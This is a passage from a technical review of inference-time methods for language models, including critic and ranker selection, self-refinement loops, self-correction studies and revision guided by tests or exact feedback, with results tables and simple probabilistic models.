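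*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) also found that the better method depends on the token budget, using 1,000 questions about financial reports. Below about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, a single call gave the better return. Above that, a pipeline that retrieved evidence, wrote several candidates and checked them did better. The two studies don't give a general threshold, because their tasks, designs and ways of counting tokens differ.

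### A critic and a ranker on the same patches

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed pool of candidates in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each of 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. It then judged the patches without seeing the hidden tests that determine whether a patch works.

The system has two stages. The first, called a critic, is closer to a verifier, since it reads one patch and votes on whether the patch solves the problem. Each patch gets five votes. The second stage, a ranker, compares the surviving patches in pairs, in both orders, and counts a win only if the same patch wins both times.

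| Selection rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average patch in the pool | 68.4% |
| Knockout tournament | 74.6% |
| Round-robin | 75.8% |
| Round-robin, after dropping patches with no approving votes | 76.4% |
| Round-robin, after dropping patches without unanimous approval | 76.0% |
| Oracle selection | 79.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the ranker. The best filter added 0.6 points, or three more solved problems, and the stricter filter added less because it rejected good patches.

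The paper's mathematics shows why two imperfect stages can still work well together. Suppose each of k candidates is correct with probability α, each of m checks rejects a wrong candidate with probability β, and each of r comparisons picks a correct candidate over a wrong one with probability ½ + σ. If the checks never reject a correct candidate, the chance of failure is at most

(1 − α)^k + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

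The first term is the chance that the pool has no correct candidate. The second multiplies the chances of error at the two stages, because a wrong candidate has to pass every check and also beat a correct one. If five checks each catch a wrong candidate half the time, it passes all of them in 3% of cases. If each comparison is right 70% of the time, the majority of nine comparisons is right about 90% of the time, so the wrong candidate would pass every check and win in about 0.3% of cases.

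This assumes that repeated calls make independent mistakes, but the experiments with recursive fusion showed that a judge often repeats the same one.

Better selection could have solved few more of these problems, because 89% of those the system failed to solve had no working patch in the pool. Doubling the pool to 16 patches raised the oracle selection score by only 0.2 points. A fuser or a reviser might produce a working patch when the pool has none, but the researchers didn't test one.

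A stronger single model did about as well for about the same price. With three comparisons per pair, the layered system solved 76.2% at $1.10 per problem, while published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking are 76.4% and $1.05. The settings differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

Judging was also unnecessary in some cases. On patches from Gemma-4-31B, picking the patch whose text was most similar to the others solved 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for the ranker. On LiveCodeBench, filtering with the public tests did exactly as well as the ranker, without any judge calls.

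### Fewer calls for the same roles

A single call can critique, rank and fuse candidates, replacing several layers. In *RTLC* (2026), a model writes ten verdicts on which of two answers is better. Another call lists the strengths and weaknesses of each verdict, identifies the most promising one, and writes a final verdict that builds on it. The final verdict differed from the majority vote on 24 questions and was right on 18 of them. A combined call saves tokens because the model reads the candidates once, rather than once each for the critic, ranker and fuser.

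A system can also save the extra layers for questions that need them. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, using disagreement between samples as a sign of difficulty. Rewriting helped most on questions where the samples disagreed, voting was usually enough on easy ones, and combining the two gave the best results. But a system that relies on disagreement would miss errors that all the samples share.

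### Commercial systems

Some companies now sell similar pipelines with far fewer layers than Archon. Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to three models at once, and a separate model reviews and combines their answers, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026).

Microsoft offers two designs in Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the first, called Critique, GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Claude checks the sources, looks for gaps and requires evidence for important claims, then produces an improved report. It therefore acts as both critic and reviser of a single candidate. Critique is the default when a customer has enabled Anthropic's models.

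The second design, Model Council, runs GPT and Claude agents side by side. Microsoft keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Showing both reports avoids a weakness of fusion, since a reader can still find a correct point that the summary leaves out, but it also gives the reader two long reports to read.

In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft (gauravanand, 2026) compares Critique with the single-model version on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. Critique scored higher by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, averaged over five runs per task.

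These gains are statistically significant, but they don't show that a second company's model is necessary. The post gives no token counts and doesn't include a comparison in which GPT reviews its own draft with the same extra computation. The grader, GPT-5.2, was from the same company as the model that wrote the drafts. A fairer test would add that comparison and use a grader from neither company.

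## Repeated critique and revision without outside checks

A developer can have a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite its own answer instead of adding more layers. The model has no test result or known answer to guide it. When PaLM 2 revised its puzzle solutions, it corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, and a loop repeats both effects every round.

### A simple model of a round

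With starting accuracy a, fix rate f and break rate b as before, accuracy after one round is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

A round raises accuracy that is below the break-even level and lowers accuracy that is above it, so repeated rounds move accuracy towards that level,

f / (f + b).

With f = 0.20 and b = 0.05, that level is 80%. A model at 60% rises to 65% after one round, while a model at 90% falls to 87.5%. With more rounds, both approach 80%:

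| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60.0% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% |
| Stronger model | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 82.4% |

Each round closes a fraction f + b of the remaining distance, here a quarter, so the early rounds bring the largest changes even if the rates stay constant.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model and tested it with eight language models on eight datasets. They asked each question again in every round, showing the language model only its latest answer. They used the rates from a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close to the measured curves. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed about the same, as the formula implies.

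The assumption of constant rates is weaker in other settings, because wrong answers to some questions are easier to fix than others. Suppose the errors are split evenly between two kinds of question, and each round fixes 40% of the remaining errors on one kind and none on the other. The overall fix rate is 20% in the first round. Fixable errors then make up a smaller share of those that remain, so the rate drops to 15% in the second round and 11% in the third. Many loops also keep every earlier draft and critique in the prompt, so the task itself changes from round to round.

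The measured rates at which a model fixes and breaks answers do change between rounds. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed a small Qwen model, guided by a larger model's problem template, through five rounds on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It fixed four answers and broke three in the first round, then fixed four and broke two over the next four rounds combined.

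### Self-Refine

The best-known loop of this kind is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, using a different prompt for each job. The prompts contain examples of feedback that quotes a phrase and proposes a specific change. Each rewrite draws on all earlier drafts and feedback. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback indicates that the answer needs no more work.

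In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. According to the feedback, this reply contains nothing about the game itself. The rewritten reply mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

These are GPT-4's scores on six of the seven tasks:

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
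|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The large gains are on tasks where an answer can be better or worse in many ways and a reader can easily see what is missing. For several of these tasks, people or GPT-4 chose between the first and last versions, so the usual caution about model graders applies to GPT-4's choices.

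Averaged over three models, the score for including the given concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over successive rounds. Each gain was about half the previous one, roughly as the constant-rate model predicts.

Mathematics scores barely improved because the feedback rarely found a problem. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong. Revision therefore rarely fixed wrong answers or broke correct ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

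### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that the reported successes of self-correction on reasoning tasks came from flaws in the experiments. Some earlier studies had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, so the model never had a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

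Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds without the key | Up to two rounds with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

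In the fix-and-break model, b is zero if revision stops once the answer matches the key. Accuracy after t rounds is then 1 − (1 − f)^t (1 − a), which approaches 100% as t grows for any positive fix rate f. A model that ignored the critique and guessed again would also improve under this rule, so the last column measures something close to coverage.

Without the key, the wording of the request greatly affected accuracy, but no wording improved it. On GSM8K, one round lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked the model to report any serious problems, and to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

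Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, found a similar effect with even less prompting. They had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The changes did give some indication of which answers were wrong. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so it changed well over twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

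Huang and colleagues' second objection was to unequal budgets. They repeated a debate experiment in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's solutions to GSM8K problems, and compared it with a vote over the same number of answers:

| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored higher than a single answer, which got 76.7%, but the second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added almost three points. On medical questions, agents that discussed the answers did slightly better than a vote, but at twice the cost.

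The third objection was that the first prompt in one Self-Refine task, writing with 20 to 30 given concepts, didn't clearly require all of them, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score on this task from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to include every concept, a later version of the same model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1. Much of the apparent benefit of revision on this task therefore came from making the instruction clear.

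The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Self-Refine reports almost no gain on mathematics, and Huang and colleagues accept that models may usefully revise for style or safety, where they are better at judging their own answers.

### A wrong draft in the prompt

A draft can do harm even when the model knows that it is wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight tasks, with and without wrong drafts in the prompt. The prompt told the model to check each draft before writing a new solution. The researchers kept only questions that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and took the wrong drafts from those models. These are some of the results:

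| Model | HMMT 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
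| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% | 47.0% | 16.9% | 13.2% |

In many settings, a wrong draft lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores by far more. The three frontier models were tested only on mathematics, where a single wrong draft never lowered their scores by more than about six points. Their near-maximum scores only partly explain this, since GPT-5 scored 76.6% on the 2024 HMMT problems with no draft and 77.7% with a wrong one.

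In the fix-and-break model, the fix rate is a language model's accuracy when it is given one wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B fixed about 21% of wrong HMMT drafts but solved 59% of the same problems from scratch. If its wrong answers could be identified, it would do much better to discard them and start over than to revise them.

To find out how the draft affected later answers, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers arithmetically to make 24. An answer such as (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) can be written as a tree, with numbers as the leaves and operations as the branch points, so a program can count the edits needed to turn one answer into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without it. The models were evidently reusing the draft's structure as well as its conclusion.

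When the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer, accuracy still fell well below the level without a draft on every benchmark except MMLU. Some models recovered when they found the error themselves. On drafts they had correctly rejected, the Nemotron models came close to or exceeded their normal accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own.

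Cheng and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, whether they were right or wrong. Its accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, fell from round to round, while a majority vote over independent answers kept improving. This result is more relevant to practice than the table because a real revision loop also contains correct drafts, which generally help.

Cleaning the draft first helped. In one method, the model writes a strategy without seeing the draft, then uses that strategy to keep only the draft's steps that seem correct and useful. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it reached with no draft. But cleaning at least doubles the computation, and a developer could use the extra computation to generate another independent answer instead. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it judged a draft wrong.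 Its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it became worse at using correct drafts.

### Second and later revisions

A revision should also be better than a fresh answer, which a developer can get with one call. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, using five models and a group of crowd workers. In one task, the participant sees a mathematics question, an answer someone chose and four lines of reasoning, and has to pick the reasoning that leads to that answer. In another, the participant guesses the 1-to-10 score that came with a film review.

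| Reviser | Matching the reasoning, first and second pass | Squared error in film scores, first and second pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1%, 78.7% | 1.76, 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9%, 81.5% | 1.59, 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8%, 95.3% | 1.79, 1.94 |
| Average crowd worker | 83.0%, 88.0% | 2.43, 2.00 |

People improved on both tasks. The models barely changed on the first and got worse on the second. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also did worse on the matching task, by 0.4 and 1.1 points.

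The researchers then ran each test ten times, comparing revised answers with new answers written without seeing the first attempt. On the matching task, revising was no better than starting over for four of the models and slightly worse for Claude. The paper's text reports no significant gain from revision on any task, but its table shows one for Claude on questions about the order of events (54.8% against 53.0%).

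As in the "Are you sure?" experiment, the models could detect some of their errors. On the matching task, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. However, the new answer was often wrong too, and right answers were so common that changing even a small share of them to wrong ones offset most of the corrections.

Tao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 up to five passes at the matching task. Each model revised its own latest answer, several of its own answers or the other model's answer. Nearly all of the change came in the first revision, which produced a clear gain only when a model revised the answer of a stronger one.

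Tao and colleagues explain this by the principle that, without outside information, a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer by rereading what it wrote. Like Tran and Kiela's argument for single calls, this leaves out what a model can gain by working longer on a problem. The experiment left little room for such work, since the prompts called for explanations of one or two sentences. They also had the model agree or disagree with "another annotator", which may have encouraged changes. A more neutral prompt reduced the losses on film scores but didn't remove them.

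### Critiques from another model

A separate critic might find errors that the solver misses. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) paired solvers with critics that were usually stronger. The critic labels each step of a solution as correct, partly correct or incorrect and explains what to change. The solver then keeps the correct steps and rewrites the rest. The loop ends when the critic approves every step or after a set limit of one to four rounds.

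Accuracy rarely rose steadily. These are four of the 11 pairings in Chen's analysis of rounds:

| Critic and solver | Test | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high and low effort | GPQA | 87.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | GPQA | 67.7% | 63.1% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 68.2% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
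| GLM-5.1 and Nemotron-3-Super | AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Nine of the 11 pairings scored higher with a limit of four rounds than with a limit of one, but all but two lost accuracy at least once as the limit rose one round at a time. A twelfth pairing, which that analysis omits, improved at every step. Every figure comes from a single run, and AIME has 30 problems, so some of the drops are probably noise.

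Improvement after the first round is also weak evidence that the loop helps, because the first round can lower a solver's score. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on GPQA without a critic, dropped five points after one round, and regained them in later rounds. Nemotron scored 90.2% on AIME without a critic and never exceeded 80.0% with its critic. At the best round for each pairing, six of 11 solvers beat their unaided scores and five fell short. Chen chose the best round after seeing the test scores, which biases these results in the loop's favor.

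Chen's largest gains need particular caution. GPT-5.4 Nano went from 26.7% alone to 90.0% on AIME, but a vote over five of its unaided answers scored 88.9%. Voting is very unlikely to raise accuracy that far for a model that is right about a quarter of the time, so the 26.7% probably reflects a fault in the set-up. GPT-OSS-20B's unaided score of 11.7% on the same contest also looks too low, because the model solved 52% of a harder selection of those problems in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

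The comparison with voting is more informative. On GPQA, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with step-by-step critiques, 89.9% with a vote of five, and 86.4% with critiques of only the final answer. The step-by-step critiques cost about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the vote. In one of Chen's examples, the solver counted a case twice in its fifth step. The detailed critique recommended keeping the first four steps and subtracting one. The general critique led the solver to abandon a sound method and make a new error.

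On programming problems, the loop failed badly with open models. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 78.9% to at most 15.4%. Chen attributes this to bugs that only show up when the program runs. But a critic that only missed bugs would leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so the fall suggests that the critic raised false objections or the system mishandled the programs.

### Why some loops help and others don't

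Differences in starting accuracy explain some of the conflict between these studies. Wan and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24 with four models. The shares of puzzles that each model fixed and broke imply these rates:

| Model | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate | Level at which accuracy would settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 33.7% | 33% | 65% | 34% |
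| GPT-4o mini | 38.8% | 25.5% | 18% | 63% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 52.0% | 33% | 45% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 86.7% | 85% | 13% | 87% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. But GPT-4o's accuracy doubled while DeepSeek-R1's collapsed, because GPT-4o had few right answers to lose. The fix rates for the stronger models are rough, since each had only about 15 wrong answers. The same loop can therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on whether a study starts with weak or strong answers.

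The high break rates are odd for a puzzle whose answers can be checked with simple arithmetic. The request for feedback probably pushed the models to change something. Wan and colleagues' method has the model restate the task as a list of quantities, rules and the problem type, then write a new answer with that list in view, without asking it to find faults. Over five tasks, one round of this raised GPT-4o's average from 34% to 51% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%, compared with 36% and 61% for Self-Refine. The method also matched or beat a vote with as many samples as it had rounds, but each round takes two calls, so the vote used fewer calls.

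The benefit of repeated revision also depends on the task. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and had GPT-4.1 check the answers against a list of about ten requirements for each problem. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to AIME problems over several rounds but gained only 0.8 points on this broader set. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Gemini's score was only about 31%, so it had plenty of room to improve. When the researchers told models which requirements they had missed, most of the large ones passed 90%, so their difficulty was in working out what to change.

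Revision doesn't help with all open-ended writing. Self-Refine worked where the model could easily notice what was missing, such as a required word or a friendlier tone, but RefineBench's essay questions require content that the model may not know it has left out.

A model also has less to work with when it revises one draft than when it revises several. Recursive Self-Aggregation, which fuses random sets of drafts, did better than repeatedly revising a single answer. With several drafts, a correct one can survive while others go wrong, and the model can use disagreements between them to find possible errors. But Cheng and colleagues found that models still struggled when most of the drafts in the prompt were wrong.

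### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. One or two will often be enough because the gains come early, but Chen's results show that the best number varies between models and tasks. Letting the critic decide when to stop adapts the number of rounds to each answer, but depends on the critic's ability to spot errors. ChatGPT, for example, would have stopped immediately on 94% of its mathematics solutions, including most of the wrong ones.

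Another rule is to stop revising when the edits become small, as *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes. When GPT-5.5 repeatedly polished the abstracts of research papers, most of the edits came in the first few rounds, after which the text hardly changed. Stopping at that point saves computation, but a text can stop changing without being good, as happens when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

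Some texts keep changing no matter how many times a model revises them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own prompt. Even after dozens of rounds, it was still replacing terms and adding special cases, although nothing had shown the prompt to be faulty. Consecutive versions typically shared only about half their vocabulary, so a rule that ends revision once the edits become small would have let the process run indefinitely.

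Under the fix-and-break model, another round is worthwhile only when the answer's probability of being right, q, is below f/(f + b). With the rates used earlier, this threshold is 80%. Agreement between independent samples gives a rough estimate of q, which fits the earlier finding that rewriting helps most where samples disagree. The developer would still need some questions with known answers to measure f and b.

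Stopping is much easier with a reliable score. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models improve programs for ten rounds, running tests after each round to measure correctness, speed and memory use. If x is the best score so far, x′ the best score after another round, g(x) the value of stopping now and c the cost of a round, the value of the best policy is

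V(x) = max{g(x), −c + E[V(x′)]}.

The developer stops when stopping is worth at least as much as running another round. Because the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, this means stopping once the score passes a threshold. A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent, so if a perfect program is worth 50 cents more than a useless one, another round has to raise the score by at least 0.02 on average to pay for itself. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the threshold was more cost-efficient than earlier stopping rules. The system also kept the best program so far, so a bad revision could waste money but not lower the score.

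## Critique backed by tests, tools or known answers

In a revision loop, a test result, a proof check or a user's complaint can give the model information it didn't have, which raises the fix rate. It can also end the loop once an answer passes, so that later rounds can't break a right answer.

The second benefit doesn't require the model to use the feedback, as was also true of the answer key in the self-correction experiments. To measure the value of the feedback itself, an experiment has to compare revision with fresh attempts under the same stopping rule.

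### One round of repair

Suppose we ask for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. The model sorts the list and returns the last item but one:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

For the list [1, 2, 3], this correctly returns 2. A second test fails, and the test program reports the input, the expected result and the actual result:

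```
input: [4, 7, 7]    expected: 4    got: 7
```

The message doesn't give the cause. The model has to work out that the function counted 7 twice, and it then removes duplicates before sorting:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

The new program passes both tests, so the loop stops after one round. But neither test covers the input [7, 7], where the program crashes instead of returning None.

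A failed test may give little help in finding the faulty line in a long program. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes FLARE, which uses a small diagnostic model to point out suspicious lines before the revision. A model has even less information when no code is run. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026), models had to predict the results of compression programs without running them, and self-reflection stopped helping after one round.

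### What different checks establish

| Feedback | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof is valid for the formal statement | Whether the formal statement matches the original question |
| Hidden tests | The program works on inputs the model hasn't seen | Whether it works on other inputs |
| Tests written by a model | The program and the tests agree or disagree | Whether the tests are right |
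| Search result | What a source contains | Whether the source is right and answers the question |
| Critique written with the answer key | The answer is wrong, with an account of the error | Whether the account of the error is right |

Hidden tests lose their value if the loop reports their failures to the model, because the model can then write a program to fit the tests. Tests written by a model can contain the same misunderstanding of the task as the program, so a wrong program can pass them, much as a wrong answer could pass Archon's written requirements.

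A search result can be relevant to a question without answering it. *TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a question about Australia's capital. One table mentions Australia and a "Capital Region" but not the city, while another lists Canberra under "Seat of Government". The system inspects the tables it finds, changes its search terms, and rejects a table if a model can't answer the question from it. On a benchmark with many near misses like the first table, its answers scored 0.361 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer when it could take ten steps, compared with 0.317 for the best conventional search pipeline. When it could take only five steps, it scored 0.284. The ten-step system found the right table for 50.7% of questions but used it for the final answer in only 43.1%, so its check sometimes rejected good evidence or stopped at the wrong table.

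A critique written with access to the correct answer is mainly a research tool, since a system that already had the answer wouldn't need a model to produce one. Researchers use such critiques to test whether a model can act on accurate feedback.

### Feedback compared with fresh attempts

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small Qwen coding models up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. Retries ended when a program passed the tests, and the conditions differed only in what the retry prompt added to the original task.

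| Added to the prompt | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first attempt, so in a study without the top row, the test output would have appeared to produce a gain of 12 points. Fresh attempts gained 18 points and used about half as many tokens. The test output did not help measurably more than the bare notice at any model size.

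Verma attributes the loss to the models staying too close to their failed programs. When they saw the previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Wrong drafts do similar harm in reasoning tasks. The loss was largest for the models with the weakest first attempts and almost absent for the 7B model, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

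*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) found more value in the test results. It used even smaller models and 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the public tests. The models made four more attempts with each kind of prompt, and a program counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases, but attempts made after the model was shown its failed program solved eight. Adding facts from the test run raised that to 26, while adding uninformative text in the same format raised it to 11. The facts evidently helped, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed program.

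Stronger models may benefit more from error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares five rounds of repair with five fresh programs on short coding problems. Repair did at least as well for three of the four models, with fewer tokens, but did worse for the 8-billion-parameter model. However, the repairs used temperature 0 and the fresh programs 0.8, so the feedback wasn't the only difference. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was not always better than the same budget of fresh programs, especially when the budget was small.

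The evidence that feedback helps is clearer when the feedback comes from a user who knows what they wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the issues in real conversations when it revised without the user's comment and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. The evaluation measured only whether the revision fixed the issue the user raised, which favours a model that has been told what the issue is.

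### How much a model gains from accurate feedback

Models barely improved their answers on RefineBench without help. The benchmark also has a guided version, which gives the model feedback after each turn on which requirements its answer failed to meet. The table shows the share of answers that met every requirement.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unguided | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
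| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

A good first answer doesn't guarantee a good revision. GPT-5 started well ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and finished 12 points behind it.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full list of requirements but no feedback on their answers. Gemini reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%. Much of the gain from guided feedback therefore came from learning the grading requirements. When the feedback covered only half of the requirements, the models fixed most of what it mentioned but still struggled with the rest.

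Answers are harder to correct this way when a problem has only one right answer. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini read the answer key, and the full solution if available, then wrote a critique of each wrong answer. A program hid the final answer if the critique revealed it. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt.

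Detailed critiques helped considerably. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, almost 27 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using every sound critique. On AIME, even the best were 15 to 25 points short of that level.

GPQA's multiple-choice questions have four options each, so a program that crossed out every rejected option would need at most four tries. Maverick, told only whether each answer was right or wrong, reached about 86% accuracy after ten tries. The researchers saw models return to the same one or two options even after learning that those options were wrong.

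For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, a model grader attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors to "feedback resistance", where the critique was clear and accurate but the solver failed to apply it. The label may be misleading, because a solver can also fail to apply a correct critique when it is unable to carry out the next step, which is a plausible explanation on AIME. Forcing the solver to avoid its earlier answers helped but didn't close the gap, and neither the solver's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained it.

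### Exact feedback on a fixed draft

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to give models exact feedback on their drafts. The tasks have rules that the program can check, such as an exact word count, required words in certain positions, or a limit on the length of each sentence. After each draft, the program reports every remaining violation. For example, it might report that the text has 112 words and the target is 100, so the model must delete 12. The model can revise up to eight times.

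| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The 19 models' average scores across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The best models scored close to 100%, and among the others, size did not predict the score well.

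The researchers also had different models revise the same drafts, and found that the difference in scores came from revision rather than the quality of the first drafts. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts on 240 exact-length tasks, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time, Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1% and GLM-4 9B 12.9%. Llama succeeded on 81% to 85% of the other three models' drafts, while those models fixed only 8% to 25% of their own.

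One experiment varied the requested change in length while keeping the draft fixed. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too much when asked to shorten the text and added too little when asked to lengthen it. For requests ranging from deleting 10 words to adding 20, the median change in length by Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero.

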